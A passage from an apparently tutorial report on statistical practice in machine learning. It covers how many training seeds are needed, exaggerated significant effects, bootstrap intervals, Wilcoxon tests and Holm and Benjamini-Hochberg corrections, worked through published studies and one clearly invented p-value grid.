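Verma also insists that the standard deviation in the formula be that of final scores across independent runs. Using the differences between successive checkpoints of one run, or the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions, gives a meaningless number of seeds.

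A smaller spread between runs reduces the number of runs needed as effectively as a larger gain does. Verma reports that training with weights stored in a compact 4-bit format had about a third of the usual standard deviation, which cut the seeds needed for one claim from 56 to about seven. Establishing such a ratio takes many runs. A third of the standard deviation is a ninth of the variance, and five runs each of two recipes with the same true spread will give variances that differ by a factor of more than 9.6 about 5% of the time. A gain found in 4-bit training also may not carry over to ordinary training.

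Colas and colleagues (2018) give a worked example of the same kind of planning. They compared two ways of making DDPG explore, by disturbing the agent's actions or by disturbing its weights. In a pilot with five seeds each, the average rewards were 3,523 and 4,905, the standard deviations were 1,341 and 990, and p was 0.1. They calculated that ten seeds each would give an 81% chance of detecting a difference of this size. But they used the threshold for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only, while the p-values they report are two-sided. With a two-sided test, ten seeds each give about a 70% chance, and an 80% chance requires thirteen each.

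A follow-up comparison with ten seeds each gave means of 3,690 and 5,323. The paper reports p = 0.0037, but its means and standard deviations give about 0.011, which is still significant.

A pilot of five runs is a weak basis for deciding how many runs an experiment needs. Colas and colleagues show that the standard deviation from five runs is 6% too low on average and can easily be 40% too low. In one of their examples, a 40% underestimate reduces the calculated number of runs from 17 to 7. They therefore recommend at least 20 pilot runs of each algorithm, which is more than most researchers make in the final experiment. If that many runs aren't feasible, a standard deviation that someone else measured over many runs of a similar recipe is probably a better guide than one from five new runs.

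### Why significant differences tend to be too large

Low power has a second cost. Besides missing true improvements, a comparison with few runs exaggerates the ones it finds.

With five runs per network, an unpaired t-test is significant when t exceeds 2.306. The measured gap between the means, in pooled standard deviations, equals t × √(2/5), so a significant result requires a gap of at least 1.46 pooled standard deviations. If the true gap is one standard deviation, the test detects it 29% of the time, and the measured gap in pooled standard deviations is then at least 46% too large. Experiments in which the measured gap matches the true gap are not significant and may never be published.

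Statisticians call this a type M error (M for magnitude) or the winner's curse. For normally distributed scores and five runs per network, its average size is as follows.

| True gap, in standard deviations | Power | Average significant gap, as a multiple of the true gap | Significant results in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 2.9 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.7 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.1 | almost none |

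The third column compares gaps in the original units, such as percentage points. At Verma's spread, a change that truly adds five points would appear to add more than eight, on average, in the five-seed experiments that found it significant. Someone who put eight points into the sample-size formula would plan a replication with six seeds per version. That replication would fail to reach significance about two times in three, and the failure might look like evidence that the change never produced a gain.

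Correcting for multiple tests makes the exaggeration worse because it raises the gap needed for significance. With five runs per network and a significance level of 0.01, the gap must reach 2.12 pooled standard deviations. More runs reduce the exaggeration. With 17 per network and a true gap of one standard deviation, significant results overstate the gap by only a little over a tenth.

### Intervals instead of significance

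The exaggeration comes from selecting results by significance. If researchers published every measured gap with its uncertainty, the average over many studies would be right. This is perhaps the best reason to adopt the proposal by Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, to report intervals instead of significance tests. Their own argument starts from how researchers misread tests, taking a non-significant difference for no difference and a significant one for an important one. An interval for the size of the improvement discourages both mistakes. It also lets researchers report something useful from a few runs without giving a yes-or-no verdict.

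Agarwal and colleagues supported the proposal with an experiment on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that allows an agent only two to three hours of practice on each game. Published scores on it mostly came from three or five runs. They made 100 runs per game for each of six agents, and another 100 for one of them. Together, the runs took between 2,400 and 3,600 days of processor time. They expressed each score on a scale where random play is 0 and an average human is 1. By drawing small sets of runs from the hundred, they could see what other researchers might have reported with different luck.

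The usual summary was the median score over the 26 games, which was very unreliable. One test compared an agent, SPR, with a version of itself whose scores were all raised by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. When SPR was compared with itself unchanged, the two medians could still differ by 20% with 100 runs of each. The median was also biased when runs were few. For SPR, its expected value changed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, while SPR's lead over one competitor was only 0.08.

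Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead of the median. Five runs of each of 26 games give 130 scores, and the interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the middle 65 or so. It has much smaller uncertainty than the median and almost no bias. To get an interval, they use a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs of each game separately, recalculates the interquartile mean and repeats this thousands of times.

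They also recommend reporting the probability of improvement, the chance that a random run of one agent beats a random run of the other on a randomly chosen task. For one task, this is the share of all pairs of runs in which the first agent scores higher, counting ties as half. In the invented example of five accuracies per network at the start of this report, the proposed network wins 20 of the 25 pairs, so its probability of improvement is 0.8.

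The probability of improvement describes how large an improvement is compared with the scatter between runs, and only its interval shows how certain the improvement is. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, Agarwal and colleagues found that several published improvements were only "50-70% likely". This does not mean, as the measure's name might suggest, that there is a 30% to 50% chance that the new agent is no better on average. For normal scores, a probability of improvement of 0.7 on a single task corresponds to a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation, and with enough runs the evidence for such a gap could be overwhelming.

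Intervals give more information than a verdict of significant or not significant. With five runs per game, the median advantage of one agent over a second had an interval from 0.01 to 0.21, and SPR's advantage over another competitor had an interval from −0.09 to 0.18. Under a significance test, the first advantage would be significant and the second would not, although the two intervals mostly overlap. In another pair, the improvement was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more, so concluding "no improvement" from the smaller experiments would have been wrong.

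The method depends on having many tasks. Agarwal and colleagues checked their intervals by drawing small sets from 200 runs of one agent and counting how often the interval contained the value computed from all 200. When they combined 26 games, 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage with five to ten runs per game, but were too narrow with three. For a single game, the bootstrap needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and in many individual games even 30 were too few. This agrees with the false positive rates that Colas and colleagues measured on one task. The BCa refinement, which Du used in the three-seed protocol, did worse here than the plain bootstrap. The t interval is therefore a better choice than any of these bootstrap methods for a new architecture tested on one dataset with five runs.

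If readers pay attention only to intervals that exclude zero, they still select for exaggerated estimates. Agarwal and colleagues note that a probability of improvement is statistically significant when its interval excludes 0.5. The benefit comes from publishing and using all the intervals.

The interquartile mean can hide training failures because it discards the lowest quarter of scores. An architecture that fails to train in one run out of five may therefore score as well as one that never fails. Agarwal and colleagues recommend also plotting the full distribution of scores, which would show the failures. They found that the ranking of agents on a larger Atari benchmark depended on which summary statistic they used, so researchers have to choose the statistic before seeing the results.

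Agarwal and colleagues found that the published scores for an agent called CURL were the best of ten evaluations made during training, while the usual practice is to report performance at the end. When they scored the baseline in the same way, it did far better than CURL's published scores. Neither tests nor intervals can correct this kind of error, and more seeds would only have measured the unfair comparison more precisely.

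Data from Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that pairing runs by seed would not have reduced the number of runs needed. If the scores of two agents have a correlation ρ across shared seeds, pairing multiplies the required number by 1 − ρ. Agarwal and colleagues ran one agent twice with the same 100 seeds and found only a small correlation, because graphics processors do not perform calculations in exactly the same order each time. Two different agents would be unlikely to correlate more strongly.

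### Five seeds in 2026

These warnings now appear in textbooks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Henderson and colleagues on how randomness and high variance make results in this field hard to interpret. It advises running several seeds, because a single lucky one is not evidence. The usual number of runs has changed less. Coakley and Gundersen found three to ten runs per network in most studies, the same range that Agarwal and colleagues gave for reinforcement learning in 2021. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* started with five seeds per method and later used fifteen.

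*Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, course slides from UPMC in Paris, also gives the figure of fifteen runs, calling it generally sufficient, and recommends Welch's test. By the formula, fifteen runs per algorithm have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of slightly more than one standard deviation. With Verma's standard deviation, that difference is a little over five percentage points.

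Some researchers use the newer methods but still read them as significance tests. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports interquartile means with bootstrap intervals, following Agarwal and colleagues, and treats two methods as different at the 5% level when their 95% intervals do not overlap. With accurate intervals, this rule would be much stricter than 5%. Two equally wide intervals just touch when the difference is 2.8 times its standard error, which corresponds to p of about 0.006 when there are many runs. Bootstrap intervals from a few runs are too narrow, which makes the rule less strict. For ordinary means with similar spreads, the two effects roughly cancel at five runs per method, where intervals that just touch correspond to p of about 0.04. With three runs per method, p is about 0.09. An interval for the difference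 itself avoids the problem, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating one when the separate intervals overlap.

Researchers who cannot do fifteen runs of everything may start with five and add more if the result is promising but not significant, but each extra test is another chance of a false positive. Testing at five runs and again at ten, with a threshold of 0.05 both times, gives a false positive rate of about 8%, and testing after every added seed gives a higher one. *AdaStop* (2023) describes a sequential test whose thresholds account for the repeated testing. It lets researchers stop early when the difference is large and use their remaining runs on the comparisons that are still undecided.

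## Eleven matched runs at several noise levels

With eleven paired runs, an exact test can give a p-value as low as 2/2048, or about 0.001, which is low enough to allow correction for several tests. In *Chaos Detection in Noisy Signals Using Refined Signal Representations*, Harężlak, Augustyn and colleagues (2026) used eleven runs to compare two ways of preparing training data for a network that labels short signals as chaotic or not. A system is chaotic when tiny differences in its starting state grow until its behaviour becomes unpredictable. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a signal one time step at a time.

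The two sides of this comparison have the same architecture and differ only in their training data. The test works the same way as it does for two architectures, because it uses only the two scores for each seed.

### Two versions of the training data

The original training set holds 70,000 signals of 100 time steps each, simulated from known chaotic and non-chaotic systems. The refined set holds 700. The researchers made it by sorting the states a system passes through into 20 clusters and cutting out stretches of signal that start near the centre of a cluster. Signals from the same cluster therefore begin almost alike, which should make chaotic and non-chaotic systems easier to tell apart.

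Harężlak and colleagues trained the network on each set with the same eleven seeds and tested every run on the same 48,840 signals. These signals came from five other systems and had noise added. Three conditions used signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 5 and 2 decibels (dB), at which the signal has ten, about three and about 1.6 times the power of the noise. A fourth added noise of one fixed size to every signal, regardless of the signal's strength. In the first experiment the training signals were clean, and in the second they had the same kind of noise as the test signals. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

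| Noise in the test | Clean training, original | Clean training, refined | Noisy training, original | Noisy training, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 39 | 70 | 83 | 81 |
| 2 dB | 51 | 82 | 66 | 76 |
| 5 dB | 56 | 80 | 72 | 79 |
| 10 dB | 67 | 84 | 86 | 80 |

After clean training, the refined set was better by 17 to 31 percentage points. After noisy training, it was better at 2 and 5 dB and worse at 10 dB. In a third experiment, with training at 2 dB and testing at 10 dB, the refined set reached 76%, compared with 67%.

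The large gains after clean training may have little to do with the refinement. Every run made 250 passes through its training set in batches of 64 signals, so networks trained on the original set made about 273,000 weight updates, while those trained on the refined set made about 2,750. Training a hundred times longer on clean signals may itself make a network worse at handling noise. Networks trained on both sets scored about the same as those trained on the original set alone, so adding refined signals did not help by itself. The paper lists the unequal set sizes as a limitation and a repeat of the comparison with equal sets as planned work. More seeds would not show whether refinement or the difference in training length caused the gains, because the imbalance is the same in every run.

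### The Wilcoxon test

For each noise condition and each metric, Harężlak and colleagues applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the eleven differences between runs with the same seed. The test ranks the differences by absolute value, from 1 for the smallest to 11 for the largest, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. The two sums always total 66, and the smaller is the test statistic W.

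For accuracy at 2 dB after noisy training, W was 1. Only rank 1 by itself adds up to 1, so the refined set gave higher accuracy with ten seeds, and the one exception had the smallest difference.

As in the sign-flip test, the p-value is the share of all 2¹¹ = 2,048 sign patterns that are at least as extreme as the observed one. Two of them have a negative rank sum of 1 or less: the one with no negative differences and the one in which only the smallest difference is negative. Two more patterns are equally extreme in the other direction, so p = 4/2,048 = 0.00195, which the paper rounds to 0.002. At 5 dB, W was 3, and five sets of ranks add up to 3 or less (the empty set, 1, 2, 3, and 1 and 2 together). Counting both directions gives p = 10/2,048 = 0.0049.

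The sign-flip test uses the differences themselves instead of their ranks. Ranking keeps one extreme run from dominating the result, but it also discards information, because the largest difference gets rank 11 whether it is slightly or vastly larger than the next. Both tests assume the same symmetry.

### An effect size that repeats the p-value

The paper reports a rank-biserial correlation next to each p-value as a measure of effect size. This correlation is the positive rank sum minus the negative one, divided by their total. With eleven pairs, its absolute value is 1 − 2W/66. It ranges from −1, when the original set does better on every seed, to 1, when the refined set does.

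At 10 dB after noisy training, the correlation for accuracy is −0.97. Solving 1 − 2W/66 = 0.97 gives W = 1, so p is again 0.00195. The same calculation works for every row because, with eleven pairs and no ties, W determines both the correlation and the p-value.

The correlation therefore measures how consistent a difference is across seeds and indicates little about its size. In the first experiment with fixed-size noise, the share of non-chaotic signals that the network recognised rose from 2% to 60%, with a correlation of 1.00. At 2 dB, the share of chaotic signals recognised fell from 100% to 91%, with a correlation of −1.00. The effect size has the same magnitude in both cases, although one change is 58 points and the other is 9. Under fixed-size noise after noisy training, a change in the mean from 76% to 77% has a correlation of 0.64, which could be mistaken for a large difference.

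### The Holm correction

Harężlak and colleagues scored each run with six metrics. The true positive rate is the share of non-chaotic signals that the network labels correctly, and the true negative rate is the share of chaotic signals that it labels correctly. The other four are accuracy, balanced accuracy (the average of those two rates), Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) and the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. They applied the Holm correction to the six tests in each noise condition as one family.

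The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It multiplies the smallest by the number of tests in the family, the next by one fewer, and so on, until it multiplies the largest by one. An adjusted value may not be lower than the one before it, so where a product falls, the procedure keeps the earlier value. These are the six tests for fixed-size noise after noisy training:

| Metric | p | Multiplier | Product | Adjusted p |
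|---|---|---|---|---|
| True negative rate | 0.0020 | 6 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.0186 | 5 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| True positive rate | 0.0674 | 4 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.0830 | 3 | 0.249 | 0.270 |
| F1 | 0.1016 | 2 | 0.203 | 0.270 |
| Accuracy | 0.1475 | 1 | 0.147 | 0.270 |

Only the p-value for the true negative rate stays below 0.05 after adjustment. It rises from 0.00195 to 0.0117, a factor of six, which confirms that the family contains six tests. A family of four would have given 0.008, and one of 24 would have given 0.047.

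Even with shrinking multipliers, the chance of any false positive in a family of tests is at most 5%. Suppose k of the tests have no true difference to find. When the procedure reaches the first of these, all k remain to be tested, so the multiplier is at least k. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the k p-values to be below 0.05/k, and the chance of that is at most k × 0.05/k = 5%. This holds however strongly the tests are correlated.

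The older Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the full number of tests, so it can never give more significant results than Holm, as *Distal outcomes in mixture modeling* points out. In the second experiment, 18 of the 24 differences are significant under Holm, and 15 would have been under Bonferroni. Ten of the 18 favour the refined set, five at 2 dB and five at 5 dB. The other eight favour the original set, including all six metrics at 10 dB. All 24 differences in the first experiment remain significant after correction, and 20 of them favour the refined set. All six in the third also remain significant, and five of them favour the refined set.

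Two of the six metrics, the rates, completely determine the other four because the numbers of chaotic and non-chaotic test signals never change. The five significant metrics at 2 dB therefore amount to one finding, that the network recognised 78% of chaotic signals instead of 52% while doing equally well on non-chaotic signals. Holm's correction is still valid for such overlapping tests, but it adjusts for six tests when two would have covered everything the network did.

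### The same p-values in other families

Grouping the tests by noise level was a choice. The second experiment's 24 p-values could also be grouped by metric or corrected all at once, with these results:

| Tests corrected together | Size of each family | Significant, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 19 |
| Six metrics at one noise level (the paper's choice) | 6 | 18 |
| Four noise levels for one metric | 4 | 17 |
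| All tests in the second experiment | 24 | 11 |
| All tests in all three experiments | 54 | 0 |

The paper's grouping and the grouping by metric give almost equal totals, but they count different results. Balanced accuracy under fixed-size noise was lower with the refined set (p = 0.0186). Under the paper's grouping, the adjusted p-value is 0.093, which is not significant. Under the grouping by metric, it is the largest of the four balanced-accuracy p-values, so its multiplier is one and it stays significant. The refined set therefore has two wins in balanced accuracy under either grouping, but one loss under the paper's grouping and two under the grouping by metric.

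The last row shows a limit of the test more than a weakness in the evidence. The lowest possible p-value for eleven pairs is 0.00098, and 54 times that is 0.053, so no result can be significant in a family of 54 tests, even though all eleven seeds agreed in 26 of them. Holm's first step uses only the smallest p-value, so it doesn't matter how many tests reach that minimum. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does take such a cluster of small p-values into account. A twelfth seed would halve the lowest possible p-value and could make those 26 results significant again.

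An unpaired rank test would also have avoided the problem. With fixed-size noise after clean training, the accuracies averaged 39% and 70%, with standard deviations of 1 and 5 points. With eleven values per group, those standard deviations are too small for the groups to overlap. When two groups of eleven don't overlap, the unpaired p-value is about 0.000003, which would remain significant after correction for thousands of tests. Pairing probably gained little here anyway, because a shared seed can give two networks the same initial weights but not the same data order when one training set is a hundred times larger than the other.

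### Families chosen after the results

No outside rule determines which tests belong together as a family. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* describes considerable disagreement over what counts as a family and repeats the usual advice to define and justify it in advance. Harężlak and colleagues state their grouping clearly but do not explain why they chose it.

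In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning in which a coin flip decided whether an answer earned a reward, to see which models would improve anyway. They applied the Holm correction within seven families of 10 to 150 tests, 290 in total, and are unusually open about having chosen these analyses after seeing the results. As they acknowledge, the correction covers only the listed tests. It cannot account for comparisons that were never tested because they looked unpromising, or for the 1,224 exploratory runs that helped them choose the training settings.

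One comparison by Mao and colleagues shows how much the grouping of tests matters. Over 16 shared seeds, models trained with random rewards on mathematics problems ended up 10.3 percentage points behind models trained on unrelated general-knowledge questions. The p-value was 0.0023, or 0.042 after adjustment within a family of 18 tests on training inputs. But they put another 15 tests on training inputs, which compared random text with and without a mathematics instruction, in a separate family. If the two families were merged, 0.0023 would be the third smallest of 33 p-values, so its multiplier would be 31 and its adjusted value 0.072.

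A family can also consist mostly of tests with too few runs to reach significance. After training on mathematics problems, accuracy fell in 25 of 32 runs and rose in six, which gives p = 0.0009 in a sign test. In its family of 150 tests, the adjusted value is 0.13. Of the other tests, 145 had eight runs or fewer, and a sign test on eight runs cannot give a p-value below 0.0078. None of these tests could be significant in a family of 150, so none could produce a false positive, but each raised the multiplier. Excluding them beforehand would have been legitimate, because the exclusion depends on the number of runs and not on the scores. The adjusted value among the remaining five tests would be 0.004.

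Mao and colleagues did plan one further family of tests before the runs it covers. Only one of its six tests gave a significant result, with p = 0.0074 and an adjusted value of 0.044. A seventh test would have raised the adjusted value to 0.052. The choice of tests can be just as arbitrary when made in advance, but researchers cannot then fit it to the results.

### Within a question or across a paper

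The main argument for correcting within each question is that the evidence on one question does not depend on how many others the researchers studied. If Harężlak and colleagues had published only their second experiment, its smallest p-values would have remained significant even when corrected as one family of 24. Correcting across all three experiments would have made them non-significant, even though the results in the other two were mostly clearer. *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* reports similar objections from statisticians, who find it absurd to correct for every test in a study, including routine checks that the groups were similar at the start. It also warns that strict rules may encourage researchers to split one project into several papers.

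The argument for correcting across the whole paper is that authors and readers pick out the most striking results wherever they occur. Harężlak and colleagues have nine families of tests, four in each of the first two experiments and one in the third. If the training sets made no difference and the families were independent, the chance of a false positive somewhere in the paper could be as high as 37%. *Prognostic and Spatial Organization of Tertiary Lymphoid Structures in Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma*, a cancer study, states that its corrections within families do not control errors across the study, and treats its secondary results as exploratory.

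Researchers can report results corrected both within families of tests and across all tests. A genetics study, *Germline HLA and KIR Variation and Disease Control After Immune Checkpoint Blockade*, ran 448 tests with false discovery rate control and found one significant result when it corrected within families. It found none when it corrected across all 448, and the lowest adjusted value was 0.299. Mao and colleagues also give values corrected across all 290 tests. Two of their results remain significant, and both show that accuracy changed more, upwards or downwards, when random text came with a mathematics instruction.

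Where the grouping does matter, the wording of the claim is the best guide. To claim that the refined set is better at some noise level, only one of the four tests has to be significant. Each test adds another chance of a false positive, so the four belong in one family. The claim that the refined set is better at all four noise levels needs no correction, because every test must be significant. If the refined set brings no gain at even one level, this claim will be wrongly accepted only if the test at that level gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. After clean training, the accuracy results meet this stricter standard, with p = 0.001 at every level.

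## Ten networks per condition across time steps and noise levels

Harężlak and colleagues needed 24 tests per experiment because they compared six metrics at four noise levels. The number grows faster when a network gives an answer at every time step, since each step at each noise level is a separate comparison. Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025) collected results of this kind in *Sensory robustness through top-down feedback and neural stochasticity in recurrent vision models* to find out what top-down feedback contributes to vision. Higher visual areas in the brain send signals back to earlier ones, whereas most artificial vision networks only pass information forwards.

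### Forty networks

Each network has three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and processes one photograph over ten time steps. In both versions, every layer also receives its own output from the previous step. The feedback version adds a connection that carries the third layer's output back to the first, where an extra layer merges it with the signal from the image. Greco and colleagues trained each version with and without dropout, which silenced each unit with a probability of one half as a simple imitation of the random variation in nerve cells. They trained ten instances of each of the four resulting kinds of network, each from new random weights.

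All forty networks were trained only on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The tests used two kinds of disturbance, each at five strengths. The first added Gaussian noise to 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95% of the pixels, with new noise at every time step. The second was an adversarial perturbation, a slight change to each pixel calculated to cause misclassification. Greco and colleagues calculated these changes on a separate small network and used the same altered image at all ten time steps.

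The feedback version has 1,590,602 parameters and the feedforward version has 1,570,522, so extra size cannot explain an advantage for feedback. Greco and colleagues got the totals this close by giving the feedforward network wider layers, with 80, 160 and 288 filters instead of 64, 128 and 256, so the two versions differ in width as well as feedback. Training ten more networks of each version would not separate the effects of width and feedback, but adding a third version with the narrower layers and no feedback would help.

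*Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* also uses ten instances of each network to compare patterns of feedback in networks that combine sight and sound. One pattern imitates the human brain, one reverses that pattern, and three have connection directions chosen at random. When the task was to recognise ambiguous sounds with the help of pictures, only the brain-like network and one of the three random ones learned to use the pictures. Ten seeds show fairly well how each of these five networks behaves, but three random patterns are a small sample for judging how unusual the brain-like pattern is among all possible patterns.

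### What they found

Maier (2026) reports in *Feedback Needs Noise*, a summary of the later journal version, that all four kinds of network reached about 70% accuracy on undisturbed images, with the feedforward ones slightly ahead. Under Gaussian noise, the networks trained with both feedback and dropout were the most accurate. Among those trained without dropout, feedforward networks did better than feedback networks. Greco and colleagues conclude that feedback makes vision robust only in combination with dropout. Their evidence from adversarial changes supports this conclusion less clearly, because at high strengths feedback also helped the networks trained without dropout.

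The journal version appeared in *Patterns* in October 2026. It adds CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in a hundred classes, and two controls. Leaving dropout on during testing lowered the accuracy of every kind of network. Replacing dropout with Gaussian noise on the units' activity made the networks less robust, and feedback then gave no advantage. Maier concludes that the effect comes from dropout specifically, not from randomness in general. The headline of the press release, idw's *Brain research* (2026), attributes the effect more broadly to randomness.

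The first preprint describes no hypothesis test. Its graphs show the average of the ten instances with a shaded band for the standard error. It uses "significantly" for some differences, such as a lower intrinsic dimensionality (roughly, the number of independent directions in which the network's activity varies), but with no test described, the word can only mean that the difference looks large. Neither the press release nor Maier's summary mentions tests or a correction for multiple comparisons in the journal version, though short summaries often omit such details.

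### When two error bands touch

A standard-error band extends one standard error above and below the mean. Checking that two bands do not overlap is far too lenient a test for a real difference, though readers often rely on it.

Suppose both bands have the same half-width, SE, and just touch. The means are then 2 SE apart. The standard error of the difference is √(SE² + SE²) = 1.41 SE, so t = 2/1.41 = 1.41. With ten instances per network there are 18 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.17. With five instances each, p is about 0.20, and with three, it is about 0.23. If the touching bands have unequal widths, p is larger. When one band has almost no width, t falls to about 1 and p rises to 0.34 with ten instances.

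Counting two networks as different whenever their bands are separate amounts to testing at a threshold of 17%. In 50 comparisons between networks that do not differ, eight or nine pairs of bands would separate by chance on average. For p to reach 0.05 with ten instances, the means have to be about 3 SE apart, which leaves a gap between the bands of about half the full width of one band.

The wireless-network study's rule, that 95% confidence intervals must not overlap, is instead too strict. With ten instances, such intervals just touch when p is about 0.005. Graphs of the same data can therefore look very different depending on the type of error bar, which may be identified only in the caption.

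Some numbers in the preprint have no error band. Greco and colleagues measured how quickly information about the object's class accumulates as they sample more units from the first layer, and they interpret a steeper slope as a more stable representation. For feedback networks under adversarial attack, the slope after the merging layer was 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ with dropout and 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ without. They drew 100 random samples of units from each network at each sample size, so each network's slope is precise. But to tell whether the two slopes differ, readers need to know how much the slope varies among ten networks of the same kind, and the text gives no standard error for it.

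### Fifty tests for one contrast

One could go beyond the bands and test the difference between feedback and feedforward networks in each cell of the grid. For networks trained with dropout, this takes 50 tests for Gaussian noise (ten time steps at five noise levels) and another 50 for adversarial changes. Repeating the comparison for networks trained without dropout brings the total to 200, and testing in each cell whether dropout changes the benefit of feedback brings it to 300.

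Ten of every hundred tests concern the first time step, when the third layer has not yet produced any output to send back. A difference at that step cannot come from the feedback signal, but it could come from the feedforward network's wider layers or from weights that developed differently because training included feedback. These tests are a useful check, and researchers who decide beforehand to use them that way can leave them out of the family of tests for a benefit from feedback.

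With 50 or more tests, corrections for the family-wise error rate become severe. For 50 tests, Bonferroni requires p ≤ 0.05/50 = 0.001, and Holm starts at the same limit and relaxes it only slowly. A claim that feedback helps over a broad region of the grid would still hold with a few false positives, so it is more natural to control the false discovery rate.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

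The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published their procedure in 1995. It controls the false discovery rate across m tests at a chosen level q, usually 5%.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest p-value the limit k × q/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Declare that result significant, together with every result that has a smaller p-value, even if some of those exceed their own limits.

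If no p-value is within its limit, no result is significant. With 50 tests and q = 5%, q/m is 0.001, so the limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on up to 0.050.

The following p-values are invented examples of results from unpaired t-tests comparing ten feedback networks with ten feedforward networks, all trained with dropout. The columns give the share of noisy pixels, and bold marks the cells that are significant under the procedure.

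| Time step | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.031 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 4 | **0.0153** | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.088 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.038 | **0.0110** |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.026 | **0.0146** | **0.0048** |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.21 | **0.0158** | **0.0062** | **0.0014** |
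| 8 | 0.57 | 0.14 | **0.0085** | **0.0021** | **0.0005** |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0.097 | **0.0034** | **0.0009** | **0.0002** |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.021 | **0.0006** | **0.0003** | **0.0001** |

The decision depends on a few ranks in the middle of the sorted list:

| Rank k | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | yes |
| 7 | 0.0014 | 0.007 | yes |
| 13 | 0.0110 | 0.013 | yes |
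| 14 | 0.0146 | 0.014 | no |
| 15 | 0.0153 | 0.015 | no |
| 16 | 0.0158 | 0.016 | yes |
| 17 | 0.021 | 0.017 | no |
| 21 | 0.044 | 0.021 | no |

All the later p-values are above 0.05, so none is within its limit, and the largest k that qualifies is 16. The procedure therefore declares the 16 smallest p-values significant, including those at ranks 14 and 15, which exceed their own limits. A common programming error is to start from the smallest p-value and stop at the first one that exceeds its limit, which would give only 13 significant results.

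Software usually prints adjusted p-values instead. The adjusted value at rank k is the smallest m × p/j across ranks j ≥ k. For rank 16 it is 50 × 0.0158/16 = 0.049. At rank 14, m × p/j is 0.052, but the adjusted value is 0.049 because rank 16 has a smaller result.

The three approaches compare like this on the same grid:

| Correction | Significant cells | First significant time step at 95% noise |
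|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 4 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 16 | 5 |
| Bonferroni | 6 | 8 |

Holm's correction also gives six significant cells. In the last column, the first significant step moves from 4 to 8 although the networks are the same, so it is an unreliable indicator of when feedback begins to help. An earlier cell may well contain a true difference that ten instances were too few to detect.

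### Why the procedure controls the share of false positives

Suppose the procedure selects some k, so that every p-value up to kq/m counts as significant. A test with no true difference has a probability of kq/m of giving a p-value that small. Even if none of the m tests had a true difference, the expected number of false positives would be about m × kq/m = kq. Since k results are significant, the expected share of false positives among them is about kq/k = q.

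This is not quite a proof, because k depends on the p-values. Benjamini and Hochberg's proof accounts for this and shows that, for independent tests, the false discovery rate equals q times the share of tests with no true difference. If 15 of the 50 cells contain true differences, the rate is 35/50 × 5% = 3.5%. Cells that share the same trained networks are not independent, and whether the guarantee holds for them depends on the kind of correlation.

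### What the 5% does and does not cover

The 5% limit applies to the average share of false positives over repetitions of the whole study, so it doesn't guarantee that every cell in a given list is right. If there are 15 true differences, all so large that the procedure always finds them, each of the other 35 cells becomes a false positive when its p-value is at or below about 0.016. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.984³⁵, or 43%, if the cells are independent. The average share is still only 3.5%, because 57% of repetitions have no false positives and a single one makes up just one sixteenth of the list.

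The guarantee does not apply to any particular cell either. In the invented grid, the cell at time step 4 and 5% noise is significant, with p = 0.0153, but no other cell in that column has a p-value below 0.26. If the researchers had tested only the lowest noise level, this p-value would have been the smallest of ten, with a limit of 0.005, and would not have been significant. It is significant in the full grid because the many small p-values at high noise raise the limit for the other cells. Increasing the p-value at step 7 and 50% noise from 0.0158 to 0.0161 would reduce k to 13 and remove the step 4 cell from the list.

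That cell is also the one most likely to attract a special explanation, for instance that feedback briefly sharpens nearly clean images before the network settles. The expected share of false positives among all 16 cells is at most 5%, but the chance that this one cell, the only one in the lowest-noise column, is a false positive could be higher. The claim that feedback helps at high noise in the later steps is much safer, because it rests on 15 neighbouring cells and would hold even if one or two of them were false positives. To make a claim about the single cell, the researchers would have to train new networks and test that cell alone.

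### Few runs and many tests

The invented grid assumes ten instances per network. With five per network, the smallest possible p-value of an exact rank test is 0.0079. The Bonferroni threshold for 50 tests is 0.001, so no cell could be significant after correction.

Benjamini-Hochberg can find significant cells, but only eight or more at once, because its limit first exceeds 0.0079 at rank 8. Eight cells with complete separation between the networks are enough. If fewer than eight are completely separated, at least 16 cells must have p-values at or below 0.0159, the next possible value, or at least 32 must have p-values at or below 0.0317, the value after that.

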